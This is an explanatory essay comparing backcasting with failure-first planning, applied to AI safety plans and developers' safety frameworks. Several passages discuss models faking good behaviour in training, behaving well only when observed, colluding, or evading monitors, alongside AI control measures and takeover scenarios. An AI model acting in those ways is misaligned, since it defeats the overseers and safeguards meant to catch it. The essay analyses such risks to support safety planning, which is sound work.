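# What AI safety plans built backward from success leave out

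## Planning from success and planning from failure

In *backcasting*, planners describe a future they want and then work back to the steps that would lead there. Many plans for developing artificial intelligence (AI) safely are made this way. The planners imagine that very capable AI systems have arrived and things have gone well, then work out what companies, researchers and governments must do now to get there. Other methods start from failure. In a *pre-mortem*, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

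A small plan shows the difference. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked students to imagine that it was two o'clock on a Saturday and that they had a date at a fancy restaurant at eight. One group had to plan the afternoon in reverse, beginning with the last step before the date. A plan of that sort might look like this:

- 8:00, arrive at the restaurant
- 7:25, catch the bus
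- 6:45, get dressed
- 6:00, take a shower
- 3:00, fetch the good jacket from the cleaner's

Suppose instead that it is nine o'clock, the evening has gone badly, and the same person has to explain why. The list might now read:

- the cleaner's closes at one on Saturdays
- the bus did not come
- each of the two thought the other had booked the table
- the other person had written down Sunday
- both arrived on time and found they had nothing to say to each other

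Every entry in the backward plan is something the planner does. Most entries in the list of failures concern other people or facts the planner took for granted, and the last one would spoil the evening even if every step went right. The backward plan is still more useful for getting out of the door, because a list of failures doesn't contain the steps she needs to take. But it leaves out the booking, because when she pictures herself at the table, she assumes there will be a table for her.

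An invented example cannot show how real people plan. A careful backward planner might well have thought of the booking, and practitioners recommend working backward partly because they believe it reveals obstacles. Wiese and colleagues ran their experiments because they knew of no study that had tested that belief.

### Backcasting and the energy forecasts of the 1970s

Backcasting grew out of a dispute over forecasts. In *Integrated Backcasting*, Wilson, Tansey and Leroy trace it to energy studies that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. The best known is *Energy Strategy* (1976), in which the physicist and environmental campaigner Amory Lovins laid out two paths that the United States might follow over the next fifty years.

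One path extended the recent past. Americans were using about 75 quadrillion British thermal units of energy a year, and most official projections put the figure for 2000 at 130 to 170. Meeting that demand would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by then, along with 500 to 800 very large coal-fired power stations. Lovins pointed out that government forecasts as recent as 1972 had ignored both conservation and the effect of price on demand. His deeper complaint was that a country that builds for the demand it has forecast ties up its money and infrastructure, so each new power station makes the alternatives harder to reach. He wrote that planners who looked forward in this way were "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy".

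Lovins began his other path with the goal of an economy that in 2025 would get virtually all its energy from renewable sources, most of them small and local. Then he worked out what had to happen, and when. Efficiency improvements came early and held demand in 2000 to about 95 quadrillion Btu. Cleaner ways of burning coal would supply energy during the transition, using equipment that solar collectors or wind-driven heat pumps could later connect to. He wrote that this path "works backward from a strategic goal", and argued that people who moved forward one decision at a time would never see it.

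John B. Robinson, who worked on similar studies in Canada, named the procedure in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, list the six steps he later settled on. The analyst determines the objectives, turns them into targets and constraints, describes the present system, specifies the variables outside the plan, builds a scenario that meets the targets, and assesses its impacts. Robinson wanted to compare the feasibility and consequences of different futures and did not offer the results as blueprints.

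The kind of feasibility he had in mind matters for everything that came after. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) quotes a definition in which the analyst works backward from the desired future to establish its "physical feasibility" and the policies it would require. Energy suits this test because engineers can calculate whether a given number of wind turbines would meet a given demand, even where, as the same article notes, nobody knows how to win political support for building them.

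Damsø and colleagues ran into this gap in their own plan for the Danish Region of Zealand to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without intervention, demand would nearly double, from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050. Savings and efficiency could bring it down to 75, well below the region's renewable supply of about 129 petajoules, and the plan included a surplus for unforeseen problems. But the region had no significant formal authority over energy planning. As Damsø and colleagues acknowledge, municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan. Showing that supply could meet demand would not give them a reason to do so.

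People who plan backward can still take obstacles into account. Lovins listed many, including more than 3,000 building codes, union opposition and badly designed electricity tariffs. He was more trusting about foreign governments. He expected that if the United States gave up nuclear power, political support for reactors would weaken elsewhere too, and that this would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That part of the plan depended on how other countries responded to it.

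Psychologists call the small-scale version of backcasting *backward planning*. A person lists a task's steps in reverse order, from the goal to the present, as in the date-night plan.

### Theories of victory and theories of change

Planners who work backward need an end to start from. Military strategists use the term *theory of victory* for a stated condition that counts as winning and a plausible strategy for reaching it. In a study of American strategy towards Russia and China, Roberts (2024) starts with a dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy", and traces the modern debate about the term to the strategist Colin Gray. In 1979 Gray complained that the United States had no theory of victory for a nuclear war. He reasoned that a government with no picture of how the war should end has no grounds for choosing how to use its nuclear weapons or which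 forces to build.

Many people found the phrase repellent in that setting because they thought a nuclear war could have no winner. Others object that victory is a poor guide to making peace, or too vague to act on. Several practical objections that Roberts collects apply well beyond war. An army can win a war and still fail to secure a lasting peace. Coalition partners may want the war to end differently. The nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke held that no plan of operations extends with certainty past the first contact with the enemy's main force. Roberts treats these objections as requirements that a good theory of victory has to meet, not as reasons to drop the idea.

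Roberts's main argument for a theory of victory is that it makes a strategy testable. Planners who never spell out why their actions should produce the result may be relying on wishful thinking about the adversary, and others can't check their reasoning. He wants planners to write that reasoning down and test it with war games, red teams and outside critics. A theory of victory can therefore work alongside methods that look for failure, since on Roberts's account it gives them specific claims to test.

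*The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy* (Hoffman, 2020) makes much the same case for a "theory of success". Hoffman prefers this term for national strategies because their purpose is rarely to defeat an enemy. One of his examples is the "New Look" of the 1950s, under which the Eisenhower administration threatened nuclear retaliation against challenges large and small. The policy was supposed to provide more security at less cost, but Hoffman judged that it "denied the adversary any real vote".

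Planners can choose the wrong end condition. Bartholomees, a historian at the US Army War College, gives the example of Saddam Hussein after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam had suffered a huge defeat on the battlefield, but his regime had survived, and by that standard he could claim to have won.

A *theory of change* is an account of how an organisation's actions are meant to produce the result it wants. The Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan* attributes the differences between these terms to which agency is speaking. The Defense Department looks for a theory of victory, the State Department for a theory of success, and the US Agency for International Development for a theory of change. People who work on AI safety have adopted both "theory of victory" and "theory of change". For them, victory might be a treaty that keeps anyone from building dangerous systems, or a technical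 method that makes such systems reliably do what people intend. Starting from such a goal is attractive in practice because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids a long, open-ended list of them.

### Methods that start from failure

In a *failure-first method*, people first list ways to fail, then ask how to prevent each one. Engineers use one when they go through a machine part by part and write down how each part could break and what would happen if it did.

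The pre-mortem applies the idea to a project. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein describes it as the opposite of a post-mortem. At the outset, the team assumes that the project has failed and asks what went wrong, whereas an ordinary review asks what might go wrong. Klein says the exercise cools the enthusiasm of people who have invested too much in a project and makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

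A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack a plan or system, or to play its opponent. AI companies use red teams to look for ways to make a model misbehave before its public release, and armies use them to argue the enemy's side.

A *war game*, or *tabletop exercise*, is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people play the parties and respond to one another. Its main advantage over a pre-mortem is that players face opponents who are trying to win. A team doing a pre-mortem imagines its own failure and has only its own ideas about what a rival would do.

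The *planning fallacy*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is one reason to expect that planners need such help. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when similar tasks ran late. Wiese and colleagues explain that this happens partly because people base their predictions on their plans. They imagine the steps from the start to a successful finish and leave out interruptions, competing duties and delays. This is also why they misjudge the date on which they will finish more than the hours of work they will put in. Forecasters can avoid the problem by setting the plan aside and looking up how long comparable projects took, but nobody has a record of earlier transitions to advanced AI. Telling people to think about obstacles led them to predict later finishing times in some studies but made no difference in others, perhaps because people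 who want to finish early explain the obstacles away.

### The safety policies of AI developers

Most backcasts are never put into practice, but one kind of AI safety plan, the *frontier safety framework*, has already governed real decisions. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

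Such a policy is usually conditional. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them. It commits to particular safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model, if the tests find such an ability or cannot rule it out.

Developers publish these policies partly to bind themselves. A company that settles its rules before a launch finds it harder to bend them under commercial pressure, and outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised. It may also hope that rivals will adopt similar rules, so that caution puts it at less of a disadvantage. Governments have added pressure too. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in connection with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to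 do so.

A safety framework combines both ways of planning. The developer has to imagine harm in order to set the thresholds. It also has to assume that the safeguards it promises will exist and work by the time a model crosses a threshold, and that it will still be willing to pay for them.

### What drops out of view

The question is what planners overlook when they assume success, and whether any method can help them see it again. The missing booking is the simplest case. An AI plan could have the same gap if its success needed something that nobody was responsible for providing. It could also fail because a competitor reacted to it, or because the planners had picked the wrong goal.

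No single kind of evidence settles this. Probability and logic can show that reasoning only about successful outcomes must hide certain failures, whatever the plan, but they can't show how often competent planners make this mistake. Published AI plans contain what their writers chose to include. A danger missing from the text may have come up in a meeting, so its absence is weak evidence that the planners didn't know about it and somewhat better evidence that nobody has publicly taken responsibility for it. The history of Anthropic's policy since 2023 is more informative because it includes what the company did when conditions changed, but it covers only one company, and nobody can rerun it under a different plan.

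Only experiments can isolate the effect of the planning method, because researchers randomly assign people to methods. But the tasks they study are small, such as getting ready for a date, which takes an afternoon, has no opponent, and has a clear end. A method that improves a student's estimate may do little for a plan that spans years and several governments.

Military history offers cases with real opponents and high stakes. But historians know how each war turned out, and hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were among all the others that came to nothing. War games can bring out a response that planners had not considered, but how often players choose it is weak evidence of how likely real leaders are to do the same. Businesses and public works offer enough finished projects to measure how often plans overrun or fall short, though the records seldom show whether anyone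 planned backward or held a pre-mortem. Hospitals and airlines have long analysed failures in systems whose parts and past accidents they know fairly well. Developers of advanced AI have a much shorter record of accidents to learn from, and the system they are analysing may change before they finish.

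## What assuming success does to the odds

Suppose an AI safety plan works only if eight conditions hold, such as the developer's tests detecting dangerous abilities, its managers acting on the results, and its rivals not racing ahead in the meantime. If each condition is 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 90% each, the chance is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the plan is still more likely to fail than to work. For the plan to have an 80% chance of working, each condition would have to be about 97% likely.

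These percentages and those in the examples that follow are illustrative, but eight is a realistic number of conditions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight for the plan Google DeepMind published in April 2025, and omits others to keep the list short.

Someone who plans backward from success can work out which conditions the plan needs, but not how doubtful they are, because all eight, even the unlikely ones, hold in every world where the plan worked.

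### Correlated conditions and repairs

Many people distrust this kind of multiplication, with some reason. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him no better than a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

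*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the case to explain what goes wrong. A forecaster has to judge each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, but people seldom revise their beliefs enough when the surprise is only hypothetical. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And because they avoid extreme probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

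The first of these errors can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy or hard for the eight-condition plan. Each condition holds 98% of the time in the easy world and 62% of the time in the hard one, so each is still 80% likely when considered alone. But the chance that all eight hold is now the average of 0.98⁸ and 0.62⁸, which is 44%. Once seven conditions have held, the world is very probably the easy one, so the eighth is about 97% likely to hold. The 17% figure is correct only if the eighth condition is still 80% likely after the other seven have held.

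People also repair plans. If they notice and fix half of the failed conditions in time, each condition's 80% chance becomes 90%, and the plan's overall chance rises from 17% to 43%. Including the easy and hard worlds as well raises it to 55%.

So the objection can change the answer a lot, depending on whether anyone can see a fault in time to fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people probably survive if they can handle AI by trying designs, seeing what breaks and trying again, and that the dangerous worlds are mostly those where this loop fails. The loop would fail if a model behaved well only until its release, or if the first accident were too large to recover from. In either case, the allowance for repairs would add the least to the plan's odds, even though these are the cases where the plan most needs it.

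Failure-first methods can produce the opposite error. A team that lists twenty ways to fail, and gives each an independent 10% chance, will conclude that its project has an 88% chance of failing. That estimate is too high because some of the twenty will overlap and others will be easy to fix.

### A warning event that most successes have in common

Some conditions help a plan without being essential to it. Consider a public warning event, such as an accident with an AI system that alarms governments but does limited harm. Let the event have a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the plan succeeds half the time, and if it doesn't, the plan succeeds 5% of the time. A hundred worlds would then divide like this:

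| | Plan succeeds | Plan fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning event | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No warning event | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Success is 14% likely, so it happens in 14 of every 100 worlds. The warning event happens in only 20 of those 100 worlds, but in 10 of the 14 successful ones (71%). Of the 86 worlds that fail, 76 (88%) have no warning event.

A planner who studies only the successes will see a warning event, such as an accident, in most of them. She may draft emergency laws for the weeks after the event and do little to persuade a public that hasn't been alarmed by one. Her plan doesn't make the event more likely, and it is of little use in worlds without one, where most of the failures occur.

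In a close counterpart from machine learning, developers often collect an AI system's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the system to act as it did in those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that the successful attempts contain "lucky draws" as well as good actions, and that a system which copies the actions can't reproduce the luck. But he also proves that the method, applied exactly, never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. In his example, a system chooses at random between an option that works 49.5% of the time and one that works 50.5% of the time. Copying its own successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

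The proof gives planning from success some support, but only by analogy, and a planner rarely meets its conditions. Russo's system learns what worked in each situation it can face. In a world with no warning event, it would copy the four successes that happened without one, while the planner copies the ten that happened with one. The proof also assumes that the environment keeps responding to each action with the same probabilities, which rival companies and governments may not do. Finally, the system learns from real attempts, while the planner has to imagine hers.

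### Planning for worlds where success is possible

Still, a respectable argument for concentrating on the successes is that work is wasted in worlds where nothing could have helped, so planners should focus on the worlds where something could. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still save her, called her "outs", and plays as if she will draw one, because playing safe would only make her lose more slowly.

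Ladish was replying to "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought human survival very unlikely, and he warned against planning inside "comfortable improbabilities". By this he meant that someone meets a fact that would doom her plan, reasons that all is lost anyway if it is true, and carries on as though it were false. He complained that people do this repeatedly without keeping count. A planner who makes five such assumptions, each 50% likely given the others, is preparing for about 3% of the possible worlds. He expected any survivors to be people who had kept planning for the world they believed they were in, and so could use a piece of luck when it came.

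Ladish accepts the warning, and thinks he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy but differ about morale. He distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". A researcher can reasonably spend her career on one of these necessary things even if she doubts the rest of the plan will succeed.

In the examples above, each of the eight conditions is present in every success, so working on an unlikely one involves no self-deception. But the warning event is missing from 4 of the 14 successes. A plan that takes the event for granted ignores those four and most of the failures.

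We can partly calculate how much attention the worlds without a warning event deserve. Yudkowsky measured progress by its effect on the odds of survival. Suppose some work multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 in any world where it is done. Where the event happens, even odds become 3 to 2, and the chance of success rises from 50% to 60%. Where it doesn't, odds of 1 to 19 become 1.5 to 19, and the chance rises from 5% to 7.3%. The gain is much larger in a world with the event, but worlds without it are four times as common. Work that helped only in worlds with the event would therefore raise the overall chance of success by 2 percentage points (20% of 10), and work that helped only in worlds without it would raise it by 1.9 (80% of 2.3).

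Those who defend planning from success are right that effort does more good in some possible futures than in others, but they go wrong when they treat the other futures as impossible. A planner has to multiply how likely each future is by how much her work would change the outcome there, and keep the two numbers separate so that she can revise either one.

The same test applies to people who focus on the worlds where things go wrong. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* concludes that researchers should generally work on the worlds where trial and error breaks down, since people probably survive in the others. That is good advice if the research can change what happens in those worlds. If it can't, working on them is no more useful than working on the worlds that were already safe.

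### Three routes with one weak point

Planners can avoid depending on a single chain by preparing alternatives. If three independent routes to the same goal each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one works is about 78%.

Now suppose that all three routes need the same condition, which is 50% likely, and that each works 80% of the time when the condition holds. Each route is still 40% likely to work overall. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, when the condition holds, and none works otherwise. The overall chance of success is half of 99.2%, or about 50%.

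Anyone who reviewed the routes one at a time would get the same 40% for each, whether the routes were independent or shared a condition. The dependence is even harder to see when looking back from success, because the shared condition holds in every successful world and each route works in 81% of them. Adding a fourth route would raise the chance of success from 78% to 87% if the routes were independent, but by only a third of a percentage point if they share the weak condition. Raising the probability of that condition from 50% to 60% would add ten points.

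The correlation that made the eight-condition chain more likely to hold also makes it less likely that at least one backup will work. People who defend a long plan because its conditions tend to hold together have the same reason to expect its safeguards to fail together.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this applies to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", using several safeguards in the hope that one will hold where another fails. In Dung and Mai's two extreme cases, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they always fail in the same circumstances.

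They compared seven techniques:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer
- AI feedback, in which a model does the rating by written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as honesty
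- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the combined results to train a stronger one

For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions could defeat it. Their answers for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical, so the two share a column here.

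| Could this defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Abilities grow very far or very suddenly | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
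| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour widely | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The entries for iterated amplification need some caution, because Dung and Mai mark it in their table as not prone to deception or collusion but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

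The three techniques that cost developers least, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven conditions. Combining them would be like the three routes with one weak point. If models learned early in training to fake good behaviour, all three could fail. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared conditions, but using them would mean accepting a less capable or more expensive system. Debate and representation engineering cover each other's gaps except in the last row of the table, though nobody has shown that they work together.

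Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show where between 50% and 78% a real set of safeguards would fall. A "yes" means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, but the analysis doesn't estimate that chance. They also chose general conditions, which are the most likely to affect several techniques, so some of the overlap comes from that choice. They left out monitoring and other safeguards that operate after training, which might catch problems that training missed.

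Software engineers have measured this effect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, running 48 AI-written versions of the program on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification that every version started from.

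The alternatives still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, a reduction of about two thirds. Giving up on backups because their failures were correlated would have meant losing that reduction. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three didn't fail at all. But if failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

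Other studies have found similar results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the reliability expected if the programs had failed independently. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. This is a problem for any safety plan in which one advanced model checks another's work.

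### Five kinds of hidden failure

A planner who reasons only from worlds where the plan worked can overlook five kinds of failure:

- A *missing condition* is something success requires that nobody in the plan is responsible for bringing about. For example, a plan needs inspectors who can check a developer's safety tests, and no one is training any.
- A *shared cause* is one fact that would defeat several of the plan's routes or safeguards at once. A model that behaves well only under observation would pass every test its developer ran.
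- A *reaction by others* occurs when rivals, opponents or governments change their behaviour in response to the plan. One company pauses to improve its safeguards, and a competitor speeds up to win its customers.
- An *unfinished plan* is one whose early steps people carry out and whose later steps they don't, which can leave things worse than no plan. A company builds AI systems to do safety research, then sets them to building stronger AI systems.
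- *Failure after the goal* means that people reach the stated goal and then lose it, or discover that it was the wrong goal. Governments sign a treaty that limits AI training, and one of them withdraws after an election.

When a plan depends on a warning event, that event is a missing condition, like the restaurant table that nobody booked. In the eight-condition chain, where each step has an 80% chance of success, the most common outcome is an unfinished plan. The first condition holds in 80% of worlds and all eight hold in 17%, so in the remaining 63% the plan starts but stops partway. In this calculation, all of those count as plain failures, regardless of what the completed steps leave behind, such as the research systems a company built before it stopped.

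Other people's reactions to a plan are harder to quantify because they change its chance of success. The warning-event example set that chance at 50% once the event had happened. If the planner publishes her draft emergency laws and AI companies spend the next year lobbying against them, that figure no longer holds, and she can't find the new one by studying the old successes.

A planner also overlooks failures that come after her goal is met, because she has already counted those futures as successes. If her goal is that no AI system has caused a catastrophe by 2040, a world in which a small group uses obedient AI systems to seize power in 2041 meets it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers a model in which the value of the future is the product of many independent factors. On that model very few futures turn out mostly great, because a single factor near zero makes the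 whole product small, however well the others went. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would be only one of those factors. Forethought offers this as one possible model among several, but if it is even roughly right, planners can meet every condition they wrote down and still lose most of what they wanted.

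## What published AI safety plans say and leave open

AI safety plans have different end conditions, and these affect which failures planners look for. Google DeepMind's plan ends when a developer can show that a very capable AI system won't do severe harm. Other plans end with a worldwide halt, a set of laws, or a limit that companies agree not to cross. A planner whose plan ends with one safe system has little reason to ask what a less careful rival will build a year later.

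### How long a victory has to last

"AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" (2024) sets the most demanding end condition, which it calls existential security. The risk of AI destroying humanity, or ruining its future for good, must be negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan that future carefully. By this standard, managing the risk from year to year is not enough, because even a small yearly chance of extinction becomes a near certainty given enough time. The paper calls for an endgame expected to last several hundred or several thousand years. Nuclear deterrence doesn't qualify, since it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

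Even this standard leaves some risk. If an arrangement has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it will last a thousand years on average, but it has almost a 10% chance of collapsing in its first century.

The advocates want the strategy for reaching this endgame to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop at once of its own accord. It also has to tell people what to do, which rules out counting on some unforeseen technical barrier to halt progress. They discuss three candidates:

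- a moratorium, in which governments agree to prevent AI development past some threshold and enforce it by controlling access to computing power
- an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce security on everyone else
- defensive acceleration, in which developers and funders push defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones and keep them there

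Each of the three endgames has an obvious difficulty. A moratorium would take more international cooperation than governments have ever managed. Mistakes in building a Leviathan could become permanent. Companies have poor incentives to favour defence, and nobody can reliably predict which inventions will help defenders more than attackers. The advocates ask for a robust overall plan rather than choosing one endgame. They want it to work whether advanced AI comes early or late and whether making it safe proves easy or hard. They expect this to produce a set of conditional plans, with different endgames for different kinds of world.

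Because these plans require a lasting result, they consider failures that could come after the goal is reached. Programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a moratorium that controlled only large data centres might hold for ten or twenty years and then have to cover personal computers too. The plans give less detail about who would create the conditions they depend on. A moratorium needs strong international institutions, for example, but no particular government has the job of founding them.

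In "AI Survival Stories" (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne assume that humanity survives into the far future and ask how that could have happened. The argument that AI will destroy humanity has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy us. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their own goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the ones that would.

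This is a very pure form of conditioning on success. Each story comes from denying one premise, so a planner can check whether her work makes any of the stories more likely. If it doesn't, she has found a problem with the plan before spending any money on it. But she can't learn from the stories who will act. Nobody can bring about a scientific barrier, and a ban needs governments that want one.

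Cappelen and his colleagues argue that each of the four stories faces its own difficulties, and they use the stories to roughly estimate the chance of catastrophe. Some of the stories can also fail for the same reason. Intense competition between AI companies, for instance, would make it harder to agree on a ban and leave less time to get the systems' goals right or to build reliable detection.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

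The plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025 is mostly about what a developer can do. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. The plan divides severe harms into four kinds: misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm; misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions; honest mistakes; and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems without any one of them being clearly at fault. The technical programme deals with misuse and misalignment.

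To address misuse, the developer tests each model for dangerous abilities, guards it against theft, restricts who can use those abilities and monitors what users do. To address misalignment, the developer trains the model to do what people intend. It also monitors and restricts the model in case that training has failed, a precaution specialists call "AI control". The end condition is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system won't cause severe harm.

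Google DeepMind states five assumptions openly:

- developers will reach AGI with roughly today's methods
- AI abilities won't level off at the human level
- nobody knows when AGI will arrive
- AI systems may speed up AI research
- abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort

The critic who counted eight conditions in this plan thought it the best from any leading AI company, but called it depth-first because it follows a single path to success. A breadth-first plan would combine several actions that depend on different conditions. The second action would still work if the first action's condition proved false, and the third would still work if the conditions for the first two both proved false.

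The plan is less brittle than its eight conditions suggest. The condition about early AI systems that would help researchers make later ones safe holds if developers can align those helpers, if misalignment in them is easy to spot, or if they can do the job without being aligned. The plan also includes AI control because the training may fail. The critic noticed these alternatives and wanted many more.

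The criticism has more force where one event would get past both lines of defence. A sudden jump in abilities could produce a model that had outgrown its training and could also evade monitors that its developer had tested only on weaker models. Google DeepMind's plan therefore depends on its assumption that there will be no large jumps, which the company can watch but can't make true. The plan also leaves structural risks out of the technical programme, such as a race in which every company cuts its testing time because the others have. Somebody could work on those risks, but the plan doesn't give anyone that job.

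### Four scenarios with one main exit

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the broadest of the plans. It covers four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies under little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

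They rate each scenario for four dangers. Lock-in here means that harmful values or a bad regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | middling |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | middling | middling |
| Threat of Sabotage | middling | low | high | middling |

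For each scenario, Barnett and Scher ask what would have to be true for it to work. A US National Project has seven such conditions, some of which conflict. For example, the government has to turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries while avoiding a war with them. Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable.

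Barnett and Scher attach about 400 research questions to the scenarios, and many of these are failure-first questions, though not labelled that way. They include how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency, and what would let countries move from threatening one another to an agreement they can verify. Barnett and Scher plan for the possibility that people will find themselves in a bad scenario and need a way out, whereas most planners assume that their preferred future, once begun, will continue to completion.

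But most of the ways out lead to an international Off Switch. A national project or a standoff based on sabotage is supposed to give way to an Off Switch, and Light-Touch to either an Off Switch or a national project. The fallbacks therefore depend on major governments becoming willing and able to restrict AI together. If they don't, a country that starts in one of the worse scenarios will probably stay there, much as the three routes in the earlier example all failed when the condition they shared wasn't met.

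Barnett and Scher also assume success in places. Their diagram of how one scenario might lead to another "assumes catastrophe is avoided at each step", according to its caption. Their ratings seem to make a similar assumption. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of Off Switch and Halt, separately from the four dangers, so its low risk of losing control appears to apply to a halt that governments have already achieved. The risk would be higher if governments tried for a halt and failed. Barnett and Scher do acknowledge the difficulty. They describe the Off Switch as something to use if and when there is enough political will, say that the research needed to end a halt safely could take decades, and call the scenario "not a complete strategy".

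Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that fills part of this gap. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and restricts dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The countries that would have to run this system have not yet agreed to it.

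### A speed limit that needs a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He outlined legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his end condition, in which people enjoy AI's benefits and the right choices have made the risks "very small".

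Amodei calls Anthropic's theory of change a Race to the Top. The company adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts good recruits, and competitors copy it to stop losing them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he reports that after a few such conversations other companies nearly always take an interest. So he has considered how others will react, at least in the way he hopes. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

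Setting a voluntary example no longer seems enough to him, and most of the new plan requires government action. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, summarises four of the five principles. Companies would have to assess a model's risks from when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most capable models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank examiners do in banks. An agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

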